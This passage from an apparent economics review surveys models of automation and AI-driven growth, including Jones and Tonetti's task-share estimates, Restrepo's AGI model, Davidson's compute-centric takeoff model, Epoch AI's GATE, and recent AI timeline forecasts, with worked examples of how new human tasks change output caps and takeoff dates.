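Jones and Tonetti estimated how fast the human share of tasks has fallen. For each industry, they asked ChatGPT's Deep Research to list essential tasks that people could in principle do, then to judge which were automated in each decade. For the US private business sector, the automated share rose from 33% in 1950 to 81% in 2023. On average, machines took over about 1.7% of the remaining human tasks each year.

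At σ = 0.3, concentrating workers on fewer tasks at this pace should have raised their productivity by 2.4% a year (1.7%/0.7). The official data imply a rise of 2.3%, which leaves about −0.1% for everything else, including people getting better at their jobs. To explain TFP growth of 1.2% a year, machines must then have improved at their tasks about 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people did at theirs.

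This calculation assumes that newly automated tasks use at least as much labour as the average human task. Jones and Tonetti defend the assumption with Moravec's paradox, the observation that work people find hard, such as complicated arithmetic, is often easy for machines. If so, firms tend to automate the tasks that take people longest.

The method also explains why freezing automation in 1950 would have removed 87% of later TFP growth. Machines would have kept improving at the one-third of tasks they already did, and those tasks would have become so cheap that capital's share of income would have fallen almost to zero. Further improvements would then have affected almost none of the economy.

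The 87% depends heavily on σ. Jones and Tonetti get 57% at σ = 0.1 and 134% at σ = 0.5, which would mean that productivity fell after 1950. The result depends even more on ChatGPT's estimate of the automation rate. If the true rate was half that, machines improved only 0.1 percentage points a year faster than people, and Jones and Tonetti report no figure for lost growth in that case.

The rate may be too high because the chatbot may have left out new tasks. The published instructions, which are for car making, tell it to include only tasks that already existed 75 years earlier. Suppose that for every 100 tasks on the private business list, 20 new ones had appeared since 1950 and people did all 20. The human share in 2023 would be 39 out of 120, or 32.5%, instead of 19%. It would have fallen by only 1.0% a year, and by the same accounting machines' lead over people would shrink to less than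 one point. Jones and Tonetti would treat much of this work as new procedures for old tasks, so the example doesn't refute them, but the result depends on that choice.

The results have also changed between versions. In Jones and Tonetti's January draft, machines improved at least 5 points a year faster than people, and freezing automation removed essentially all TFP growth. By March the gap was at least 3 points. Markus' Academy's *Past Automation and Future AI* (2026), a summary of a talk they gave in February, puts automation's contribution to past growth at "around half". Automation is important under all three estimates, but they vary too much for a forecaster to treat the 87% as settled.

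The estimate of today's human share also allows the output cap to start from today's economy, which already has plenty of machines. Suppose the human share is now 19%, labour earns 58% of income, and the human share falls to 5.7%. The ratio of the cap to current output is:

(1/0.58)^(σ/(1 − σ)) × (0.19/0.057)^(1/(1 − σ))

The first part is the gain from having unlimited machines for the tasks machines already do, and the second is the gain from people doing a smaller share of tasks. Output could rise to about 19 times today's level at σ = 0.5, or seven times at σ = 0.3. At 10% growth a year, the economy would reach those levels in about 31 and 20 years, respectively, so growth could look transformative for a generation and then slow sharply. If people instead kept 21% of tasks, slightly more than this estimate of their current share, output could rise by only about 40% at σ = 0.5.

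### Two simulations of the future

Jones and Tonetti base their forecasts on a model in which research produces ideas, ideas improve machines, and better machines take over more tasks. Research uses the same mix of tasks as the rest of the economy, so automation speeds up research as well as production. They run the model once with machines improving as fast as they have across the private business sector and once with all machines improving as fast as those in the computer industry.

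| | Continuation of the past | Break with the past |
|---|---|---|
| Machines' lead over people in productivity growth | 3.6 points a year | 9.5 points a year |
| Growth | 2.5% a year by 2075 | More than 6% by 2030, almost 10% by 2040 |
| Infinite income | Not in the next 75 years | Around 2060, unless people must always do some essential tasks |

Infinite income comes from the equations, which leave out limits such as energy and raw materials. It means growth becomes too fast for the model to describe. If people always keep 3% of tasks, growth in both simulations eventually falls to about 0.5% a year, the rate at which Jones and Tonetti assume people get better at their work.

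In the slow simulation, whether people eventually lose every task makes almost no difference for 75 years. A forecaster who finds the slow simulation plausible can therefore ignore the question when forecasting to 2050. In the fast simulation, it matters within about 35 years. But the fast simulation starts with growth of 4.2% a year, about twice the actual US rate, so it is better read as a scenario than as a projection of current trends.

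Whether growth ever explodes depends on how strongly automation feeds back into research. Jones and Tonetti measure this with a number, Φ:

Φ ≈ (people's yearly improvement + automation rate/(1 − σ)) / growth rate of output

Growth explodes if Φ is above 1, unless people permanently keep some essential tasks, and settles at a steady rate if Φ is below 1. With people improving by 0.5% a year, output growing by 3% and σ at 0.3, Φ equals 1 at an automation rate of 1.75%, slightly above the chatbot's estimate of 1.7% for the private business sector. In the slow simulation, Φ was above 1 in the January draft and 0.95 in March, so the revisions reversed the prediction for the very long run. They changed the forecast for 2060 much less, from 19% above the current growth trend to 13%.

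The results of the fast simulation have also changed. Jones's slides from May, *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), show growth reaching 13%, and Bayesian Investor says this happens in 2040.

Bayesian Investor thinks even this is too slow and expects at least 30% growth by 2040. The post argues that σ stops mattering once the weak links are no longer human, and that AI and robots will outperform people by about 2030 at every task the economy needs for growth. The first claim is largely right, although shortages of energy or materials could still limit output. The second is a forecast about robots, but its main evidence comes from tests of AI on cognitive tasks. Jones and Tonetti think people will still be doing jobs such as rewiring a renovated building or helping a confused dementia patient through the night for at least several more decades.

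### If computers can do all essential work

Firms in an economy near the output cap would have an enormous incentive to automate the last human tasks. Machines' output would be nearly free, so almost all income would go to workers. At σ = 0.5 and h = 5.7%, each worker would earn about 300 times what they would produce without machines. The cap can last only if no machine can do their work for that wage or less.

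*We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) assumes artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning that some finite amount of computing power can do any job, including physical jobs if it controls suitable equipment. It also assumes that total computing power grows without limit.

Restrepo divides work into bottleneck work and supplementary work. Output can't grow without limit unless the amount or value of bottleneck work does too. Possible examples are producing energy, delivering goods and advancing science. Supplementary work can stay at a fixed amount without limiting growth or becoming ever more expensive. Restrepo suggests arts and crafts, hospitality and judicial work as examples.

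In this model, machines eventually work on every bottleneck task, though people may work alongside them. Suppose a robot could rewire old buildings today, but the computing power would cost $2,000 an hour. Firms would hire electricians instead. As the rest of the economy grew, rewiring would become scarcer and electricians' pay would rise. Once their pay reached $2,000 an hour, firms would start to use robots, and a shortage of electricians could no longer hold back growth.

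The cost of that computing power also limits electricians' pay. People may keep some supplementary work, but only because it pays too little to be worth automating. Output eventually grows as fast as computing power, while labour's share of income falls towards zero.

Comparative advantage doesn't keep AI out of bottleneck work. If people specialised in some of that work and AI did the rest, the output of the human part would stay nearly fixed while everything else grew. The human part would become so valuable that moving some computing power to it would raise total output.

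Computing power could take a long time to far exceed human labour. Restrepo estimates that the economy's computers can perform about 10^21 operations a second, and one human brain the equivalent of between 10^15 and 10^18. The combined capacity of 8 billion people is therefore 8,000 to 8 million times that of the computers. By Restrepo's figures, computer capacity grew about a thousandfold between 2007 and the early 2020s. At the same pace, it would match people's combined capacity between the mid-2040s and about 2060, and labour's share of income could then be at most half. Current data centre construction could bring the date forward, and the estimates for the brain are very uncertain.

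Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025), in *Discussion*, doubt that computing power can replace people in everything. Sports fans value human struggle, for example, so a robot athlete wouldn't be the same product. Thompson et al. add that this may not matter for growth, because machines need to do only enough tasks for output to keep rising, and athletes could stay human without limiting the rest of the economy.

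Their doubts about resources are more serious. Materials such as rare earths could become weak links even if machines did all the work. Growth in computing power may also slow. Microprocessor performance relative to price improved by 48% a year in 1994–2004 but by 8% a year in 2008–2013, although the chips used for AI kept improving for longer. Better algorithms have made up for much of this, and from 2014 to 2023 they improved language models as much as a 22,000-fold increase in computing power would have.

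Thompson and colleagues also thought that some skills might need far more computing power than others. Their example was ARC-AGI-2, a test of unfamiliar puzzles, on which the best AI scored 16% in 2025 and the average person scored 62%. That example is now much weaker, because GPT-6 Astra has reached 99.9% on the next version of the test.

Restrepo finds that workers on average earn more after AGI than before it. Thompson and colleagues object that this compares full automation with no automation, whereas workers today already benefit from partial automation. Their pay could therefore fall during the rest of the transition.

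Growth never becomes explosive in Restrepo's model, even after machines take over science, but it can in Jones and Tonetti's. Much of the difference comes from how the models treat investment. Restrepo assumes that computing power grows at a rate set outside the model, so a richer economy doesn't build data centres any faster. In Jones and Tonetti's model, extra output pays for more machines and research. This is more realistic, because companies fund data centres partly from the income they expect from AI.

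### Automated research

AI could affect growth soonest through research on AI itself. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, model several research fields in which progress in one makes research in others more productive, as when better chips speed up work on software. Higher output also pays for more research. These two feedback loops raise growth, while diminishing returns slow it as new ideas become harder to find. Growth explodes if the two loops together are stronger than the diminishing returns.

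In their simple simulation, AI does all software research and 5% of research elsewhere, and growth becomes infinite within six years. Like Jones and Tonetti's result for 2060, this is what the equations imply, and it depends on software research having no human tasks. If people kept 5% of the tasks in software research, then by the formula for the cap, effective research effort could not exceed 400 times that of an all-human team at σ = 0.5, or 42 times at σ = 0.2. Research would still be much faster than now, but extra AI researchers would eventually add nothing.

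Davidson and colleagues find that bottlenecks don't prevent an explosion if automation advances quickly enough. Under the formula for the cap, with σ = 0.5, the cap would quadruple every year if the human share of research tasks halved every year. It would rise too fast to hold growth back much.

New human tasks in research could stop that process. Suppose the human share halves every year, but new tasks that only people can do, such as checking a new kind of AI-generated result, add one percentage point each year. The share then stops falling at 2%, because halving it removes one percentage point and the new tasks add one back. The cap on research effort, which would otherwise keep rising without limit, levels off at 2,500 times the effort of the all-human team.

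*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about human tasks. If these tasks shrink too slowly as a share of AI research, they account for more and more of its cost and eventually limit how fast it can go. The paper adds that AI systems must need less compute to run as well as become more capable. Otherwise a fixed stock of chips can run only a fixed number of automated researchers, which isn't enough to sustain exponential progress.

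Even if no research tasks are left to people, adding researchers may not speed up research proportionally. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, points out that two teams that make the same discovery achieve little more than one. Some experiments also have to wait for the results of others. A factory, for example, could not double its productivity in ten minutes no matter how many engineers it hired.

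AI researchers should be easier to coordinate than people, since they can share code and start with the same knowledge. But if methods for dividing up research improve more slowly than the number of AI researchers grows, an explosion would take longer or might not happen. The six-year figure leaves out this constraint, and its size is unknown because, as Trammell notes, hardly anyone has studied how fast those methods improve.

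### Which new tasks limit growth

A new task can limit growth in the long run only if the economy can't do without it and machines can't take it over. The table gives an invented example of each combination.

| | People keep the task | Machines learn the task |
|---|---|---|
| Essential | An engineer must by law approve every change to an AI-run power grid. Growth slows for as long as the law lasts. | Someone has to find faults in a new type of robot. Growth slows until AI can do it. |
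| Optional | Musicians perform a new kind of live show. People have jobs, and other output can keep growing. | Software writes a novel for each reader. People gain a new product, and no human task limits its supply. |

Only essential tasks that people keep should count towards h when a forecaster calculates the output cap. Suppose people keep 5.7% of tasks but only a fifth of those are essential. Leaving out the optional ones reduces h to about 1.2%. At σ = 0.5, this raises the cap from 308 to about 7,000 times the all-labour level, if workers are willing to leave the optional jobs.

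It is often hard to tell which tasks are essential. Restrepo counts judicial work as supplementary, but businesses might invest much less if courts couldn't enforce contracts. By Restrepo's definition, work is essential if a fixed amount of it would become ever more valuable as the rest of the economy grew. Rising pay for the work and a rising share of spending on it would be early signs that it is essential.

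High pay also gives firms a reason to automate, so an essential task probably won't stay with people just because it is hard to automate. Customers insist on a person for some work, such as live music, but that work is usually not essential. The most likely lasting limits on growth are therefore essential tasks that governments reserve for people, such as approving new medicines or authorising the use of weapons. How long those tasks hold back growth would depend on political choices as well as what AI can do.

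## Adding new tasks to a takeoff model driven by computing power

Growth models usually include an assumed rate at which machines take over tasks, or one extrapolated from the past. Davidson's 2023 takeoff model, published with Open Philanthropy, is meant to predict that rate, and Davidson directly considered how new tasks would change the forecast. The model predates most of the AI systems people now use, so its structure is more useful today than its predicted dates.

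### From computing power to tasks

Davidson starts with every cognitive task in the economy and weights each by what people earned doing it in 2020. If people earned twice as much from reviewing contracts as from translating documents, contract review counts for twice as much. Cognitive tasks include anything the brain does, so a plumber's diagnosis of a leak is included, but the physical work of replacing the pipe is not. AI can "readily" do a task if using it would be profitable and firms could make the necessary changes within a year.

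The next step is to estimate how much effective compute it takes to train AI that can readily do a given share of the list. Effective compute is the number of operations in the training run multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms relative to 2020 algorithms. If a new algorithm gets the same result from half the operations, effective compute doubles. Davidson's best guesses are 10^32 operations for 20% of tasks and 10^36 for all of them, and a formula gives the estimates for other shares.

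| Share of 2020 cognitive tasks AI can readily do | Effective compute in the largest training run |
|---|---|
| 5% | 10^30.6 |
| 10% | 10^31.1 |
| 20% | 10^32 |
| 50% | 10^33.7 |
| 100% | 10^36 |

The gap from 20% to 100% is four orders of magnitude, a 10,000-fold increase. The length of takeoff depends heavily on this number, and the evidence for it is weak. People with larger brains score slightly higher on IQ tests, and extrapolating from that suggests a gap of about two orders of magnitude. GPT-3 took about 300 times as much computing power to train as GPT-2, and Davidson guessed that two more jumps of that size might be enough, which would mean a gap of about five orders of magnitude. He considered anything from one to eight plausible.

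History gives a reason to expect a wide gap between AI that can do 20% of the cognitive tasks people did in 2020 and AI that can do all of them. *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds* suggests that people may have automated more than 80% of the cognitive tasks of 1700, when most people worked in farming, using methods that came nowhere near automating the rest. AI might likewise reach 20% by exploiting its memory and speed, and still be far from 100%.

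### How long takeoff lasts

The effective compute in the largest training run is a product of three things:

effective compute = efficiency of algorithms × operations per dollar × dollars spent

Because these factors multiply, their growth rates add when measured in orders of magnitude. In Davidson's toy model, the total grows by about 0.7 orders of magnitude a year at first, while developers put a rising fraction of the world's AI chips into a single training run. Growth falls to about 0.4 orders of magnitude a year once that fraction can't rise further. The average is about 0.5, so growing by four orders of magnitude takes about eight years (4/0.5).

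Unlike the toy model, the full model includes AI's contribution to its own development. The *Description of the Full Takeoff Model* gives three equations of the same type as the output equation, one each for goods and services, hardware research and software research. As training runs grow, AI takes over more tasks in all three. Research then speeds up and GDP rises, which pays for larger training runs. In the model, investors notice AI's potential when it can readily do about 6% of tasks, and spending surges.

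| Version of the model | Time from 20% to 100% of tasks |
|---|---|
| Toy model, without help from AI | 8 years |
| Full model, without help from AI | 12 years |
| Full model, best-guess inputs | 5 years |
| Median of 10,000 simulations with varied inputs | 3 years |

The median is below the best guess partly because many simulations have a smaller gap and some assume that AI research is much easier to automate than other work. Takeoff lasts less than 0.8 years in a tenth of the simulations and more than 12.5 years in another tenth. The median date for AI that can do the whole list is 2043.

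These dates refer to what AI could do. Davidson expected that, as long as AI remained under human control, its actual use would take roughly ten years to rise from 20% of tasks to over 95%, because of slow adoption, political resistance and caution.

### Davidson's fix for new tasks

Davidson acknowledges in a footnote that "there are not literally a fixed set of tasks in the economy" and that AI will help create new ones. So an AI system that can do all the cognitive tasks that existed in 2020 may be unable to do all the ones that exist in 2043.

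Historical arrival rates give a rough idea of how outdated the list could become. If new work arrives at 0.4% to 1.2% a year, it would make up only 1% to 4% of all work after a three-year takeoff. But the list dates from 2020, and by 2043 new work would make up 9% to 24%. Most of the error would therefore build up before takeoff starts, and a forecaster could remove much of it by drawing up a new list when AI reaches the 20% mark.

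Davidson's *Takeoff speeds report* (2023), the full version of the work, proposes keeping the task list fixed by treating an apparently new task that AI can't do as a new use of an old task that AI can't do. The old task then becomes more important. If people start auditing AI systems, for example, the model could count this as more of the judgement and investigation that auditors already did.

To account for new tasks for people, a forecaster lowers the elasticity of substitution between tasks (σ), so that the tasks people still do limit output more, and raises the training requirement for full automation to cover any new tasks. Davidson suggests raising σ for new work that AI does itself, such as a service that only AI makes possible. A forecaster who expects both kinds of new work would have to estimate which effect is larger.

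While automation is incomplete, lowering σ makes research and GDP speed up less during takeoff and makes takeoff last longer. Davidson's best guess for ρ is −0.5, which corresponds to a σ of about 0.67. At that value, automating half of all tasks could raise output up to eightfold if AI did its half in unlimited quantity. At a σ of 0.5, the limit is fourfold.

But no single value of σ can stand in for new tasks, as the next table shows with an invented example that isn't from Davidson's work. The old list has 100 equal tasks, people gain 20 new ones that AI can't do, and σ is 0.67. The table uses the formula for the output cap and leaves out physical equipment. The last column gives the σ a forecaster would need to get the same cap from the old list alone.

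| Share of the old list automated | Output cap, old list only | Output cap with 20 new human tasks | σ needed to match it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 8 times | 5 times | 0.57 |
| 75% | 64 times | 19 times | 0.53 |
| 90% | 1,000 times | 64 times | 0.45 |
| 100% | No cap | 216 times | None |

A forecaster who set σ at 0.57 would get the right cap on output halfway through automation, but a cap more than three times too high at 90%. Once AI does every task on the old list, no value of σ gives the right cap, because the model has no human tasks left to limit output. Only the training requirement can then account for the new tasks. The fix is therefore reasonable for the early part of takeoff, but the date of full automation depends almost entirely on how much the forecaster raises the requirement.

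Davidson had doubts about the fixed list too, calling it misleading in the full report, warning that it may cause other problems, and conceding that new tasks make "% of cognitive tasks" a less meaningful measure.

### Does the fix assume the answer?

A critic of the model objects that the fix makes the training requirement, previously a fixed number, depend on when full automation arrives, because it has to cover every task that exists at that point. A later date allows more new tasks, which raise the requirement and delay the date further. So a forecaster needs to know the path of AI progress before choosing an input to a model that is supposed to predict it.

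The objection is correct about entering a single higher number, but the forecaster can resolve the circularity by repeating the calculation. Suppose that effective compute starts 4 orders of magnitude below the requirement and grows by 0.5 orders of magnitude a year, while new tasks raise the requirement by 0.1 a year. The forecaster first ignores new tasks and gets eight years. Eight years of new tasks raise the distance to 4.8, which takes 9.6 years to cross. Allowing for 9.6 years of new tasks gives 9.92 years, and further rounds converge on ten. The method works whenever effective compute grows faster than the requirement, but the forecaster still lacks evidence for the 0.1 figure.

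The critic also argues that the model's parts are too interconnected for anyone to change the meaning of one input safely. For example, if a forecaster allows for new tasks by raising the requirement for full automation from 10^36 to 10^39 but leaves the requirement for 20% at 10^32, the formula that fills in the other shares lowers the requirement for 5% from 10^30.6 to 10^29.5. Adding hard tasks therefore makes the easy tasks easier to automate, and the surge in investment comes about two and a half years sooner.

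This side effect is large enough to matter. In this example, takeoff lasts about 8.6 years with the current formula, but it lasted 11 years when the critic rewrote the formula to keep early requirements roughly unchanged. A forecaster who uses Davidson's fix should therefore hold the early requirements in place while raising the final one.

The critic concludes that anyone who expects new tasks should stop using the model. That seems too strong if takeoff comes soon and is short because, as the critic accepts, few new tasks would appear in time. The conclusion is more persuasive if takeoff is forecast for the 2040s or later, because the forecaster would be guessing at two decades of new work.

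### A moving finish line

The toy model is simple enough to show the effect of new tasks without these complications. Let s be the yearly growth of effective compute and x the yearly rise in the training requirement caused by new tasks, both in orders of magnitude. The distance left to cross shrinks by s − x each year, so:

takeoff time = 4 / (s − x)

This formula and the numbers below are an illustration, not a result from Davidson's work, and nobody has measured x. The growth rate of 0.5 is the toy model's average, and 0.8 matches the full model's five-year takeoff. The last column uses 2.0, a 100-fold rise each year, which Davidson considered possible during takeoff.

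| Yearly rise in the requirement (x) | s = 0.5 | s = 0.8 | s = 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 years | 5 years | 2 years |
| 0.1 | 10 years | 5.7 years | 2.1 years |
| 0.25 | 16 years | 7.3 years | 2.3 years |
| 0.5 | Never | 13.3 years | 2.7 years |

New tasks cause long delays only when AI progress is slow. At x = 0.25, they add eight years to the slowest takeoff and less than four months to the fastest. If the requirement rises as fast as effective compute, AI never meets it.

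The delay is also smaller if progress speeds up during takeoff, because AI covers the extra distance at the end, when progress is fastest. Suppose s starts at 0.4 and rises by 0.16 a year throughout takeoff, reaching 1.2 after five years. Takeoff still lasts five years without new tasks. With x = 0.1 it lasts 5.4 years, compared with 5.7 at constant speed, and with x = 0.25 it lasts 6.2 years, compared with 7.3.

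The table assumes that new tasks appear at a steady rate per year. If AI creates them, faster AI progress would bring more of them, and x would rise with s. If every tenfold increase in effective compute adds tasks that raise the requirement by 0.2 orders of magnitude, takeoff is 25% longer at any speed, so eight years becomes ten and two years becomes two and a half. The same two assumptions, a constant arrival rate and a constant reinstatement ratio (R), gave very different results for fast automation earlier.

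A new task raises the training compute needed for full automation only if AI needs more compute for it than for the hardest task already on the list, so the number of new jobs is a poor basis for estimating x. If AI can do everything a scientist, a judge and a chief executive do, it can probably also do the cognitive part of most newly invented jobs. New tasks could then make up a quarter of all work while x stayed at zero.

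The case for a positive x is that people may respond to automation by moving to work that is unusually hard for AI. But if that work is hard because training data or feedback are scarce, more effective compute might not help, and a time lag would represent the delay better than a higher compute requirement.

### How fast effective compute is growing

Davidson cautiously assumed that algorithmic efficiency doubled every two and a half years, or 0.12 orders of magnitude a year. Later estimates are much higher. Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks* combined many tests of AI into one scale and compared models' scores with the computing power used to train them. It found that the training compute needed to reach a given capability fell about sixfold each year. That is 0.78 orders of magnitude a year, so better algorithms alone would cross Davidson's gap in about five years.

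OpenAI and Anthropic have begun to publish a different measure of progress, pretraining loss. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) shares the figures for Anthropic, where Kaplan is chief science officer. Pretraining loss measures how well a model compresses text after the first stage of training, and it has fallen over time at both companies. It can help forecast how strong a model will be at the end of that stage. But it leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage that teaches models skills such as writing code, so forecasters can't use it alone to estimate what share of tasks AI can do.

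The size of training runs isn't enough either, because effective compute also depends on how efficient the algorithms are. Suppose the largest run takes 10^26 operations and algorithmic efficiency has grown sixfold every year since 2020. The run would count as about 5 × 10^30 on Davidson's scale, enough for AI to readily do about 6% of the tasks on the 2020 list. If efficiency had grown only threefold a year, the same run would count as 7 × 10^28, too little to automate even 1% of tasks in the model.

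Under the sixfold assumption, if the largest runs stay at 10^26 operations, AI would reach the 20% mark in under two years and fully automate the 2020 list in about seven, around 2033. That is a decade before Davidson's median. If the finish line moved by 0.1 a year from now on, full automation would take one more year. These dates are much less certain than the size of the delay because they depend on the guess of 10^36, which could be wrong by several orders of magnitude in either direction.

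The growth rate of algorithmic efficiency is disputed. The LessWrong post *Catch-up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year* argues that the rate is far higher when later models match a capability that an earlier one has already reached. One commenter replied that this result depended on a few models, such as Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3, whose developers had used huge amounts of computing power to make up for inefficient algorithms. The commenter argued that any successor would look like a great advance compared with these models.

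Multiplying algorithms by computing power is also a problem because some algorithms help little in small training runs and a lot in large ones. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives an invented example of a technique that improves efficiency by 10% in a run of 10^20 operations and fourfold in a run of 10^25. If much past progress depended on scale in this way, part of the sixfold gain came from larger runs and would shrink if runs stopped growing. Davidson thinks the effect is probably small, given how AI companies are likely to measure their progress, and asks the companies to publish the data that would settle the question.

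AI has begun to speed up AI research, but the size of the effect is uncertain. METR estimated that AI caused 80% of the recent acceleration in Anthropic's research. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, puts the share below half, because a company whose researchers become more productive has good reason to also buy them more computing power for experiments.

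### GATE

Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) builds on Davidson's approach and adds a fuller model of the economy. In the model, a single planner decides how much of the world's output to consume and how much to invest in chips, research and other capital. The planner can use computing power to train a more capable AI system or to run more copies of an existing one. A given system can also do somewhat harder tasks if it uses more computing power on each one.

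The link from computing power to tasks is a straight line on a logarithmic scale. Nothing changes until effective compute reaches a threshold, and after that each tenfold increase automates the same share of the list:

share automated = starting share + (1 − starting share) × (orders of magnitude above the threshold / gap)

With a gap of four and a starting share close to zero, each tenfold increase automates about 25% of tasks. Once the share reaches 100%, it stays there.

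*GATE* has a fixed set of tasks. The paper lists this as a limitation, noting that some commentators expect new tasks to prevent full automation. Epoch AI left new tasks out because they would make the model much harder to solve and because labour markets were not its main interest.

A user can partly work around this. The model accepts any curve relating effective compute to the share of tasks automated, so the user can widen the gap to account for new tasks that appear because of AI progress. In the example where each tenfold increase in compute raises the requirement by 0.2 orders of magnitude, the gap grows from four orders of magnitude to five. But if new tasks appear each year regardless of AI progress, the share of tasks AI can do should fall whenever effective compute stays constant, and a curve that depends only on compute can't represent that fall.

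In an optional part of the model, the user enters several possible curves with a probability for each, and the planner invests cautiously until events rule some of them out. A forecaster who is unsure about new tasks could include a few curves with wider gaps. This seems better than choosing a single value of x, since x has not been measured.

In *GATE*, workers who lose their tasks either move instantly to the tasks that remain or stop working for good. New tasks would matter most in the second case, because they could give those people something to do, but the model cannot include them. It also leaves out AI's effect on research outside computing, so its growth forecasts may be too low even if its task list is too short. Epoch AI advises users to treat the model as a guide to general patterns and to put much less trust in its exact numbers.

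### Timeline models in 2026

Newer models mostly forecast the automation of AI development instead of the share of tasks automated across the whole economy. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) predicts the dates of milestones such as an "Automated Coder", which fully automates coding, and superintelligence, which is much better than the best people at nearly all cognitive tasks.

AI Futures Project's *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026) defines the first milestone more precisely. AI counts as an Automated Coder when the leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. A later milestone is AI that is at least as good as top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

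Neither definition depends on the tasks of a base year. A company that had to choose between its engineers and its AI in 2028 would consider the coding work it had in 2028, including any kinds that did not exist in 2026. The threshold therefore moves as the work changes. This avoids the main weakness of Davidson's list, but the definitions don't show how far the threshold will move.

One of the update's methods also partly accounts for new tasks through its data. It estimates how many times faster AI makes engineers at AI companies, then extends the trend. If engineers spend some of the time they save on new work, such as checking AI-written code, the measured speed-up should already be lower as a result.

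The simplest version uses only three numbers. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the forecasters, estimated that AI was making coding twice as fast, that the speed-up minus one was doubling every five months, and that an Automated Coder would correspond to a 20-fold speed-up. The speed-up minus one then has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or about 21 months. That suggests an Automated Coder would arrive in early 2028.

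If new coding tasks for people slowed the doubling time from five months to seven, the milestone would arrive after about 30 months instead of 21. Uncertainty about the current speed-up has a similar effect. An earlier METR study estimated it at only 1.04 to 1.2 times, although METR thought this was too low. If the speed-up starts at 1.2 times, the milestone is about 33 months away.

The full version of the model also assumes that AI will eventually do every coding task. The forecasters chose this because a curve that only approached 100% would leave people with some important coding tasks forever, which they think is unrealistic. They are probably right about coding, since people have no obvious lasting advantage in it. But applying the same curve to the whole economy would ignore the tasks that law or customers reserve for people.

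METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) has eight inputs, compared with 33 in the AI Futures Model. It criticises the larger model for relying too much on projected growth in the length of tasks AI can finish. Changing one input could move that model's forecast for the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049. The AI Futures Project has since added the coding speed-up and AI companies' revenue as alternatives, and gives the speed-up the most weight. It also describes the idea that training compute alone determines capability as "increasingly fraught".

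METR's choice of a 99% threshold rather than 100% matters once new tasks appear. By the arrival-and-lag formula, if people do each new research task for a year before AI takes it over, AI's share of the work settles at about 99.6% with the lower historical arrival rate and just under 99% with the higher one. New tasks would not keep AI's share below a 95% threshold unless they arrived much faster or AI took several years to learn them.

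These models either forecast progress as fast as technology allows or cover only AI research, so they don't forecast when AI will do most of the economy's work. To extend them, a forecaster would have to add physical tasks, slow adoption and new work outside AI companies. Of these, slow adoption probably matters most for new tasks. If AI could do every task on the 2020 list by 2033 but firms took another ten years to use it, new work would have had 23 years to build up rather than 13. At the historical rates, it would make up 9% to 24% of all work in 2043, compared with 5% to 14% in 2033.
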